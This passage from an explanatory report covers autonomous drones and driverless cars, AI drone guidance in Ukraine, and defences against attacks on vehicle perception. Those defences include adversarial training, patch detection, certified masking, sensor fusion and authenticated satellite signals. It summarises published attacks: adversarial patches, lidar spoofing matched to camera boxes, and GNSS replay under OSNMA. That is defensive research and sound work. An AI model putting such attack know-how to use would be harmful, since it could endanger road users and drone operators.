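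A human pilot, MinChan Kim, won the next championship final in January 2026. He narrowly beat a drone from the Abu Dhabi team TII Racing in a best-of-nine match, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), which carries the organisers' press release. TII Racing had set the event's fastest autonomous lap, at 12.03 seconds. Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي* reports that Kim often let the drone lead and flew cleanly behind it. The score was tied at four races each when the drone hit a gate in the last race and could not recover.

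Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, told the newspaper that the difference between Kim and the drone was that Kim could crash and carry on. She added that unfamiliar lighting could affect the drone's camera and turbulence from another drone could disturb its sensors. In a race between four autonomous drones earlier that day, two hit gates almost at once, a third spiralled off course and only one finished cleanly.

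### What a marked course leaves out

A racing drone only has to find gates its designers already know about. Live Science reports that the Delft drone flew without a preloaded map, but the team's paper describes a flight plan that contains the gate positions. Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends heavily on rectangular gates, whereas human pilots adapt to other shapes without training.

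A gate is also easy to see. At 30 metres, a 1.5-metre opening is 16 pixels wide in the example camera, while a 1-millimetre strand covers about a hundredth of a pixel. Blur and vibration make the gate difficult to detect at 100 km/h, but it still appears in the image.

Swift was trained with even more detailed data from its course. The team recorded flights there with an external tracking system, measured the errors in the drone's position estimates, and added those errors to the simulator. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that the system can fail if the surroundings look different from how they did in training.

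*Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (Green, Xing and colleagues, 2026) showed that such learning can be so narrow that a controller in effect memorises one flight. The researchers took a controller trained on a figure-of-eight course and added one gate on the path it already flew. The drone cleared the new gate but then crashed. Another controller turned the wrong way on an unfamiliar course because its training course had required that turn.

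The team then trained a single controller on many courses at once and replaced each course when the controller stopped improving on it. On courses it had never flown, this controller succeeded 69.8 percent of the time when it received exact positions, and a version that used images succeeded 60.8 percent of the time. An earlier method succeeded 2.4 percent of the time, and controllers trained on one course never succeeded. The new controller was only about 15 percent slower than the single-course controllers on the courses they were trained on.

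Variety in training helped only when the team chose it well. Placing training gates at random, instead of along a smooth path that a drone could fly, cut the combined score for success and speed by about half. This supports broad training, but somebody has to decide which variations are realistic.

Those results are limited to gates. The images showed the next gate at full brightness and later ones progressively dimmer, so the controller did not have to identify the relevant object. All the real flights, on four courses, succeeded, but the drone used position data instead of images. Green and colleagues have not tested moving gates or unfamiliar obstacles. A controller that can fly a new arrangement of marked gates may still hit a net hung between two of them. No race has included an opponent who altered the course to make the drones fail.

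### Final-approach guidance in Ukraine

In Ukraine, opponents alter drones' surroundings, and jamming often cuts the link between drone and pilot. Both armies therefore want drones that need less human control. Reports on their progress often use "AI drone" for anything from a drone whose camera follows a selected object to a weapon that chooses its own target.

| Function | What a person does | Status in public reporting by early 2026 |
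|---|---|---|
| Final-approach guidance | Selects the target on a screen | In regular use |
| Navigation by matching the ground to stored images | Sets the mission | In use on some drones |
| Marking possible targets in video | Checks the result and decides | In use, with frequent misses |
| Searching, choosing and striking without supervision | Launches the drone | Trials and claims, with no independent confirmation of reliable use at scale |

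In final-approach guidance, the software keeps following whatever the pilot selected even if the video link then fails, which makes it useful under jamming. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, apparently from 2025, compares this to the focus tracking in an ordinary digital camera. The pilot has already searched for the target, recognized it and decided to attack.

CSIS concluded that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield and that people still made the decisions to engage. It also reported that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones of all kinds it built that year.

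The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) also found that neither side was using such drones at scale. Both had turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control and cannot be jammed by radio. The report also describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle but swerved at the last moment and struck a pile of debris.

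### Manufacturers' figures and independent evidence

The most widely quoted figure is the improvement in hit rate. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised it from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law sells guidance modules, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's rate rose from 20 to 80 percent in preliminary results.

These figures agree, but they do not confirm each other independently. CSIS relied on interviews, and Azhnyuk was describing his own product. Neither account gives the number of flights or shows that pilots used the old and new drones in similar conditions. CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces expected a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target rather than at an exact point. Even if accurate, the figures measure how often a drone arrives rather than how well its software recognises a target.

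Accounts conflict on how far away drones can recognise targets. CSIS gives an average range of 1 kilometre in combat. A Ukrainian manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres, and called the technology "raw". Different cameras and targets could explain the gap, and neither figure comes from a published test.

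Later testimony is no clearer. The founder of a German company told Euromaidan Press that its software identified Russian vehicles with more than 80 percent certainty. That figure appears to be the confidence the software displays beside each vehicle, not how often it is right. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces said that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots spotted. He has less reason to exaggerate than the founder does, but he gave no numbers.

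Some drones reportedly also choose their own targets. In May 2025, a Ukrainian specialist reported that Russia was testing groups of two to six drones that could strike without an operator's approval. Ukraine's digital minister said that a Ukrainian carrier drone could find and attack targets with two smaller drones. The Institute for the Study of War considered the carrier drones' autonomy unclear because they were still in trials. IEEE Spectrum described thermal modules in the wreckage of Russian Shahed drones. These modules suggest that such functions are spreading, but wreckage does not show how reliably they worked.

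By early 2026, more than a dozen people interviewed by Euromaidan Press broadly agreed that each function existed but that nobody had combined them reliably at scale. One developer said both sides already had the full capability but rarely used it, and expected wider use within 18 months. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that one-off demonstrations of full autonomy were feasible but mass deployment was not. They disagree partly about whether a successful demonstration counts as having the capability.

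Telling targets apart is a bigger obstacle than reaching them. Kate Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that the software could tell a tank from a person, but nobody had solved the problem of telling a soldier from a civilian, or a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one. She also suspected that marketing drove much of the talk about AI. The newspaper saw no chance that Ukraine would soon let drones select their own targets in long-range strikes over cities.

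### Driverless taxis by comparison

Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the Ukrainian drone company Sine Engineering, told the Kyiv Independent that his company was not pursuing full autonomy. He said Tesla had worked on self-driving for ten years with enormous resources and still had no product that a person could be sure of. Waymo is a counterexample, with public service in 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

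At that scale, even a small failure rate would be obvious. If the taxis failed as often as the Delft team's most reliable racing controller, nearly 6,000 rides a day would fail in California. The comparison is unfair to a racing drone, which flies near its physical limits, but it shows how much the standards of success differ.

Waymo also controls its operating conditions in a way an army cannot. It opens service in defined areas and extends them as it chooses. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes one such expansion in October. The company can keep its cars out of a district until it has mapped and tested the roads. A drone unit has to fly where the enemy is, and the enemy may have put up nets there the night before.

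The number of rides shows that the service works routinely, but it does not measure safety. Waymo's cars have hit chains and gates, and they have not yet driven enough miles to establish their rate of fatal crashes. Hubbard reports that nearly half of the miles in California were driven without a passenger. Like a drone, an empty robotaxi has nobody inside who can be hurt, but it still drives among pedestrians and cyclists.

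The ride totals also do not measure how well the cars cope with deliberate interference. If someone tampered with the surroundings on one ride in 100,000, Waymo's cars would have met about 15 such cases in California in September. That could be enough to expose a weakness if the company recognised the tampering, but a count of completed rides does not separate these cases from ordinary journeys.

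## Defences and how they are tested

Developers have to attack a vehicle themselves to find out how well it copes with deliberate interference. Some defences make the recognition network harder to fool. Others limit the damage when the network fails, by using another sensor, earlier images or a cautious manoeuvre.

### Training on attacked images

The most direct way to strengthen a network is adversarial training, which puts the worst-case objective of Mądry and colleagues into practice. It alternates between an attack and a correction. The attack is an inner search for the change δ that raises the loss most, usually in small steps:

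δ ← clip[ δ + α × sign(slope of the loss at x + δ) ]

The slope at each pixel shows whether a brighter or a darker value would raise the loss. The search changes every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and "clip" reduces any change that exceeds the permitted limit to that limit.

The outer update then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the altered image:

θ ← θ − η × slope of the loss with respect to θ

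Here η sets the size of the adjustment. A change that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones, so the search has to run again in every round. Each search step takes one pass forwards and backwards through the network, and the update takes one more. Training with a ten-step search therefore takes about 11 times as much computation. It also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Mądry and colleagues' enlarged network classified 87.3 percent of them correctly, while similar networks reach about 95 percent with ordinary training.

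Results have improved slowly since then. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard set of strong attacks. *MeanSparse* (2024) reached about 75 percent, and 62 percent on the larger ImageNet, where the attacks could change each pixel only half as much. Bartoldson and colleagues projected that even with vastly more computing, accuracy on CIFAR-10 would not rise much above 90 percent. People also seemed to level off near 90 percent on the attacked pictures, because some attacks had changed what the picture showed.

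These figures apply to faint changes spread over the whole image. With a patch, the inner search also has to cover every position. A 50×50-pixel patch fits in 134,689 positions in a 416×416-pixel image, even without changing its size or angle. *IPG* (2025) argues that calculating a new patch in every round is impractical for object detectors, and that a network may learn to resist only the patches used in training. In benchmark tests from early 2026, detectors became most robust when trained on a mix of strong attacks with different aims, but the tests did not include patches.

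### Detecting and removing patches

Another approach leaves the network alone and cleans the image first. The software looks for a region that resembles a patch, blanks it out and passes the rest to the detector. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared nine such defences on 11 detectors of people. They used 94 kinds of patch, each calculated with full knowledge of a detector but not of the defence. The scores are average precision out of 100:

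| Defence | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 |

PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres. NutNet takes about 71 milliseconds, in which the same car travels about 1 metre, but is still too slow to clean every image from a camera that takes 30 a second.

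NAPGuard located the patches most accurately, but NutNet prevented more of the attacks. A developer who measured only how well a defence finds patches would therefore choose the less protective one. Patches that look like natural pictures were harder to remove because their statistics resemble those of ordinary images. Training the defences on the team's varied collection of patches raised their scores by an average of 15 points.

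Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them from 3 to 9 metres away. The defences scored 30 to 50 percent lower when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on than at other angles. This is a problem for cars, because when a pedestrian in the car's path is carrying a patch, the camera is usually close to head-on to it.

### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change its answer. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) provides such a defence for image classification without having to locate the patch. It covers part of the image with a blank mask and checks whether the label changes.

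The number and size of the masks depend on the largest patch the designer wants to resist. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions along each side, the spacing s and the mask width m are

s = (n − p + 1) ÷ k, rounded up

m = p + s − 1

For an image n = 224 pixels wide, a patch p = 32 pixels wide and k = 6 mask positions along each axis, the masks are 64 pixels wide and spaced 33 pixels apart. The 36 masks overlap enough that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is.

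Take a picture of a stop sign with a patch that makes the network report a speed limit. PatchCleanser processes it as follows:

1. It applies each of the 36 masks in turn and classifies the 36 results. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. Here, a mask that hides the patch gives "stop" and the others give "speed limit", so they disagree.
2. It takes each mask that produced a minority label, leaves it in place and adds each of the 36 masks on top. If all 36 new labels agree, it returns that label. With the patch already hidden, every second mask still gives "stop".
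3. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label from the first round.

An attacker who knows the method might design a patch that produces a false minority label, such as "give way", under a mask that leaves the patch visible. In the second round, one of the added masks hides the patch and the label goes back to "stop". Because the labels disagree, the software discards "give way".

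The proof depends on one condition. The network must classify the clean image correctly under every single mask and every pair of masks, which makes 666 different combinations in this example. If it does, no square patch up to the chosen size can change the answer, whatever its pattern or position and however much the attacker knows. The certified accuracy is the share of test images that meet this condition. Xiang and colleagues report these results for ImageNet:

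| Largest patch, as a share of the image | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 59.0% |
| 8% | 46.1% |
| 25% | 20.5% |

On clean images, accuracy was about 84 percent for the three smallest patch sizes, less than a point below that of the undefended network.

The guarantee covers one square patch, and it weakens if the attacker can use other rectangular shapes or a second patch. In a test on 500 images, certified accuracy was 68.2 percent against a square covering 1 percent of the image, but 49.8 percent against any rectangle of that area. It was 45.8 percent against two 1-percent squares, compared with 63.2 percent against a single square covering 2 percent.

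If software crops the image tightly around a stop sign 75 centimetres wide, a patch covering 2 percent of the image is a square with sides of only about 11 centimetres. The guarantee does not cover larger stickers or multiple stickers. The method also took 672 milliseconds per image, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 9 metres. A version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds but had a certified accuracy of only 44.3 percent.

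### Newer certificates

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the two rounds with one. Its masks overlap so that exactly k hide any possible patch. If the labels for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the software returns that label. The number of classifications grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square, and the paper claims a certified accuracy up to 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's. That claim needs independent checking. An attacker who controls the labels for every masked image that still shows the patch might also make a wrong label appear exactly k times, so the proof has to rule out such ties.

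A more basic limitation is that PatchCleanser certifies clean test images whose correct labels engineers already know. On the road, the car has only its camera image, which may already contain a patch. Checking that image directly doesn't work, because any patch that changes the label also makes the masked versions disagree, which prevents certification.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, get round this by combining up to four masks and applying different tests depending on whether the image seems to contain a patch. They compared MRCert with *PatchCURE* (2023), a faster relative of PatchCleanser, and with VOT, which classifies many small parts of an image and combines the answers. The last column shows the share of ImageNet pictures that each method could certify both when clean and after any permitted attack:

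| Patch and method | Accuracy on clean images | Certified when clean | Certified in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of image, VOT | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 0.5% of image, PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | Not possible |
| 0.5% of image, MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 2% of image, VOT | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| 2% of image, PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | Not possible |
| 2% of image, MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

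Against the larger patch, MRCert can give a trustworthy certificate on the road for fewer than one picture in six. It did somewhat better against an actual attack, certifying 24.8 percent of the pictures that had fooled the undefended network. PatchCURE certified none of these pictures and could not identify which of its answers were safe to trust, but it labelled more of the patched pictures correctly, 62.2 percent against MRCert's 49.0 percent.

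A label can be wrong even when its MRCert certificate is valid, because the proof assumes that the network would have classified the clean picture correctly. Certification is also slow, taking 34 hours on one graphics card for the 50,000 ImageNet test pictures, or about 2.4 seconds each.

Cars and drones need to locate several objects in an image, and certified results for that task lag behind. The term "certified detection" is confusing because it usually means a guaranteed alarm rather than a guaranteed bounding box. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean an alarm. An alarm is easier to guarantee than a correct label. Xiang and colleagues certified 74.3 percent of images with an alarm-only method, but an attacker could make the system refuse to answer at will.

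*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to images with several labels, but it does not locate the objects. *DetectorGuard* (2021) is closer to what a vehicle needs. It runs a patch-resistant classifier beside an ordinary detector and raises an alarm if the classifier finds signs of an object where the detector has drawn no box. Later masking methods certified more objects, and recent work offers statistical limits on how far an attack can move a box. The headline percentages from 2025 and 2026 are for classification, so they do not measure the share of pedestrians a car is certain to detect.

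### When two sensors are better than one

A cross-check between sensors can catch an attack that affects only one of them. Lidar measures a projected pedestrian as a flat wall, and a camera shows an empty road where a spoofed lidar reports a car. If each sensor misses an obstacle with probability 0.01 and the misses are independent, both miss it with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Independence is a strong assumption, and a single type of difficult obstacle can break it. Imagine that 0.5 percent of obstacles are wires or nets, which each sensor misses 90 percent of the time, and that each misses 0.55 percent of all other obstacles. Each sensor's overall miss rate is still about 0.01, but the probability that both miss is

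0.005 × 0.9² + 0.995 × 0.0055² ≈ 0.0041

This is 41 times the figure we would get if all misses were independent, even though the sensors fail independently within each group. If every miss had the same cause, the second sensor would add nothing and the probability would be 0.01. Someone who hangs a net chooses that cause on purpose, and when a car or drone meets the net, the probability that both sensors miss it is 0.81.

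In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao and colleagues calculated the shape of a solid object that would fool both sensors at once. They report success rates above 90 percent against systems that combined the two. Radar might have detected the object, which is why designers look for sensors that work on different physical principles rather than just adding more.

In 2022, Hallyburton and colleagues at Duke University and their partners got past fusion in a different way, by making the false lidar data agree with the camera. A bounding box in a camera image doesn't give the object's distance, so the object could be anywhere in a pyramid-shaped region that widens away from the camera. False lidar points inside that region match the box around a real car but put the car at the wrong distance. Spoofing that ignored the camera had failed against fusion, but this version significantly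 affected all eight perception programs the team tested, some of which used only lidar and others both sensors. In simulation, it also worked over successive images, so the tracker accepted the false distance.

The car's apparent size offers a partial check. In the example camera, a car 50 metres away is 11.5 pixels wide, and at 20 metres it would be 29, so a large shift should be obvious. A shift from 50 to 45 metres changes the width by only 1.3 pixels, which is well within the detector's normal error.

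Cross-checks also have the same trade-off as combining visible-light and thermal detectors. A vehicle that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle has more false alarms, but if it brakes only when both agree, an attacker can hide an obstacle by blinding just one.

### Consistency over time

Software can also compare each image with the ones before it and look for implausible changes, such as a lorry that vanishes for a tenth of a second or a pedestrian moving at 60 km/h. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that raises an alarm when an object's movement doesn't fit its label. Such checks work best against brief projections and patterns that fool the detector only intermittently.

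Defences that check every camera image have to be very accurate because they run so often. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a check with one false alarm per 100,000 images would raise about one an hour. Waiting for several suspicious images in a row reduces alarms but delays the response. Abrupt changes can also be real events, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van.

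Consistency checks do not catch a deception that is itself consistent. Striped paint looks the same in every image, and *FlyTrap*'s patterns keep the tracker's false box moving plausibly enough to evade published checks.

### Authenticated satellite signals

Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have offered an operational service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Each satellite uses a secret key to calculate short codes, adds them to its navigation message, and broadcasts the key about half a minute later. The receiver stores the message, waits for the key, and uses it to check that the codes match the message. Anyone can then read the key, but it is too late to forge a message with it, provided the receiver knows the approximate time. A digital signature lets the receiver confirm that the keys come from Galileo.

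OSNMA, Galileo's service for authenticating navigation messages, stops spoofers from forging satellite positions or clock data. It rarely raises false alarms, but buildings and trees can interrupt the message and prevent the receiver from completing the check. A receiver that ignored every unverified satellite might lose its position in a city street. OSNMA also doesn't stop jamming.

Authentication codes prove what the satellite transmitted, but not how long the signal took to arrive. An attacker can therefore record real signals and replay them. If every signal arrives late by the same amount, the receiver treats the delay as an error in its own clock and calculates the position of the antenna that made the recording. A precise clock would reveal the delay, but few small drones carry one. A clock that is wrong by one part in a million drifts by 60 microseconds in a minute, and a radio signal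 travels 18 kilometres in 60 microseconds.

*Practical Spoofing Attacks on Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication* (2025) describes replay attacks that stay within the timing rule of Galileo's authentication scheme (OSNMA), and forgeries that work if the attacker can first corrupt the receiver's clock. Authentication makes spoofing harder but does not prevent it, so a vehicle still needs to compare its satellite position with its cameras and inertial sensors.

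### Recognising unfamiliar input

A monitor for unfamiliar input tries to notice that an image resembles nothing in the training data. Softmax probabilities are poor evidence for this. In the earlier example, they were the same for class scores of 4, 1 and 0 as for −6, −9 and −10. A common alternative keeps the total amount of evidence:

evidence = log[ sum over classes of exp(score) ]

The first set of scores gives 4.1 and the second gives −5.9, so a threshold between these values would separate them. Such a monitor may detect an odd vehicle or a strange paint scheme without having a class for it, but it cannot detect a strand of netting that left no usable trace in the image.

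Hostile scenes are rare on most roads, so nearly all of a monitor's alarms will be false. If one scene in 10,000 is hostile, and the monitor flags 95 percent of hostile scenes and 1 percent of ordinary ones, then in a million scenes it will raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A car that stopped for every alarm would be useless, but a car could reasonably respond to each one by slowing down a little or checking another sensor.

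An attacker can search for a pattern that fools the network and also looks familiar to the monitor. Carlini and Wagner did this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and got past all ten detection methods they examined. They used small digital images, and an attacker has less freedom with a printed pattern, but a developer cannot assume that the monitor is harder to fool than the network it protects.

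### Falling back to a safer action

Once a check raises an alarm, the vehicle needs a safe response. Slowing down is often the best one because it shortens the stopping distance. With a half-second delay and braking of 6 m/s², a car that reliably detects obstacles at 20 metres can stop in time from 46 km/h. If an attack halves that range to 10 metres, the safe speed falls to 30 km/h.

Every fallback depends on some part of the system still working, and gives an attacker something to exploit:

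| Action | What it relies on | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down or stop | Correct detection of traffic around the car | Anyone who can trigger the alarm can block a road |
| Hover | Position or motion estimate | The drone drifts, or waits until its battery runs low |
| Climb | Height measurement and clear space above | There may be wires or a net overhead |
| Return home | Position estimate | A false position sends the drone elsewhere |
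| Land | A safe, visible patch of ground | Somebody can take the drone |
| Hand over to a person | An attentive driver or a working radio link | The person reacts too late, or jamming cuts the link |

Sharifi and colleagues report that a small drone that loses its control link may hover, return home or land, depending on how its autopilot is set up. They also report that even modest interference has forced commercial drones into these modes. Returning home is a poor choice if the attacker is also spoofing satellite signals. Radios that hop between frequencies make the link harder to jam and suit small drones. Antenna arrays that cancel interference are usually too heavy for them and use too much power.

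Robotaxis have a similar weakness. In 2023, activists in San Francisco found that they could immobilise one by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. Stopping prevented a collision, but it also let anyone with a cone take the car out of service.

A fallback can also cause harm when the vehicle's software misclassifies an event. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the robotaxi pulled over as programmed and dragged her about 6 metres. Nobody had attacked the car, but an attacker who can control which alarm a car raises may also be able to control how it responds.

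Handing over to a driver takes time. Under United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a car must normally give an unresponsive driver at least ten seconds before it begins an emergency manoeuvre, and must generally brake at no more than 4 m/s² during that manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in those ten seconds and another 163 while stopping. That distance is suitable for a planned exit from a motorway, but an obstacle that has just defeated the sensors will be much closer.

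### Attacking the defence itself

Testing a defence against old attacks shows only that it stops those attacks. In an adaptive attack, the tester knows how the defence works and designs an attack to get past both it and the network. Without this test, a defence can appear strong just because it makes the attacker's usual calculation fail. Rounding pixel values, for example, makes the slope zero almost everywhere, so the inner search stalls even though harmful changes still exist. The tester can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation and continue the search.

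In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partly. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more, even though most of the designers had already tried adaptive attacks. A tester therefore has to tailor the attack to each defence and keep trying after the first attempt fails.

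Some simple checks reveal a poor test of a defence. An attack with more freedom should succeed at least as often as one with less, and an attack with no limits should always succeed. Full knowledge of the model should never make the attacker do worse. If any of these checks fails, the attack is weak, and the defence's good score is little evidence that it would stop a stronger one.

Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass the patch defences they tested. Defences with complex or partly random models held up relatively well, as did those that looked for properties common to all patches. A certified defence need not be tested against adaptive attacks within its limits, because the proof already covers them, but its designers still need to test it against patches larger than the proof allows for.

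### Trials at working speed

A good test also has to measure what the vehicle does. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues argue that fixed image sets miss effects that spread through the whole system, and judge defences partly by whether they run in real time and how much computing they need. A defence that helps the vehicle detect an object, but half a second late, may improve its score on an image test without preventing a collision.

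Speed changes what the camera records. When a car approaches a sign Z metres ahead and X metres to one side at v metres a second, the sign moves across the image at

f × X × v ÷ Z² pixels per second

where f is the focal length in pixels. For a sign 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side, the example camera with an exposure of a hundredth of a second records a blur of 0.2 pixels at 8 km/h and 1.9 pixels at 72 km/h. The extra blur may destroy a printed pattern's detail, which helps the car. It may also hide the patch from software designed to remove it, and the faster car has fewer images in which to recover. A slow trial cannot show which effect is larger.

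Important simulation results need to be confirmed in closed-loop trials with real sensors. Each trial needs comparison runs with no attack and with a pattern of the same size that was not designed to fool the system. The defence also needs to be run separately on ordinary roads to count false alarms.

Reports should give results separately for each condition. If a defence succeeds in all 90 daylight trials but fails in 8 of 10 at dusk, its overall failure rate is 8 percent, but an attacker who learns this will wait for dusk and succeed 80 percent of the time. The DECISIVE tests of drones against mesh are structured in a way that allows results to be reported by condition.

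Test results also depend on the measure used. *ARMOR* (2026), which trains detectors to find cars from the air despite patches, measures the detector's confidence in real cars but adds average precision to its main results. Confidence alone would give a perfect score to a detector that labelled everything a car. *AdROD* (2026), a defence for driving, uses a confidence threshold of 0.3. With that threshold, an attack that cut confidence from 0.9 to 0.31 would count as having failed, although a car with a higher threshold would miss the object. Sharifi and colleagues found no standard benchmark for jamming, and studies use such different jammers and measures that their results are hard to compare.

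### Road standards and military test programmes

Road-safety standards divide the problem in a way poorly suited to hostile environments. ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics, but a camera that misreads a painted lorry may be working as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such limitations. It requires developers to look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, including previously unknown ones, and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. It covers foreseeable misuse but leaves deliberate attacks to cybersecurity standards.

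The main cybersecurity standard for cars, ISO/SAE 21434, requires manufacturers to list threats, rate their risks and decide how to deal with them. UN Regulation 155 makes a similar process compulsory for new cars in the many countries that apply it, and its list of threats includes false satellite messages. A sticker on a road sign is hard to fit into this scheme because the attacker never touches the car or its software. Neither document sets a maximum success rate for patches, camouflage or lidar spoofing. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles but also contains no pass-or-fail attack test.

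Some rules specify physical tests at realistic speeds. NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It also includes tests for needless braking. The test targets are meant to resemble ordinary cars and people, so passing does not show whether a car would detect a pedestrian with a patterned umbrella.

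DARPA's programme on Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which began around 2020, looked for defences that would work against broad classes of attack. It also funded shared resources for testing them, including Armory, a platform for running repeatable attacks on defences, and APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches in real places. APRICOT contains 1,011 images of 60 patches. Zheng and colleagues' collection is far larger, with 94,000 images, but its patches were added digitally. In 2024, DARPA began passing GARD's tools to the Pentagon's digital and AI office. The programme produced better ways to expose weak defences, but no general defence.

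DARPA's newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is designed to test complete weapons and vehicles. DARPA wants a permanent team of specialists to attack AI-enabled ground and air systems in operational exercises, combining physical patterns with electronic and cyber attacks. This is much closer to how an opponent would behave than a test of one network with one patch. DARPA has published the programme's aims but has said little about which attacks worked, with good reason, since the details could expose weaknesses in equipment that soldiers are about to use.
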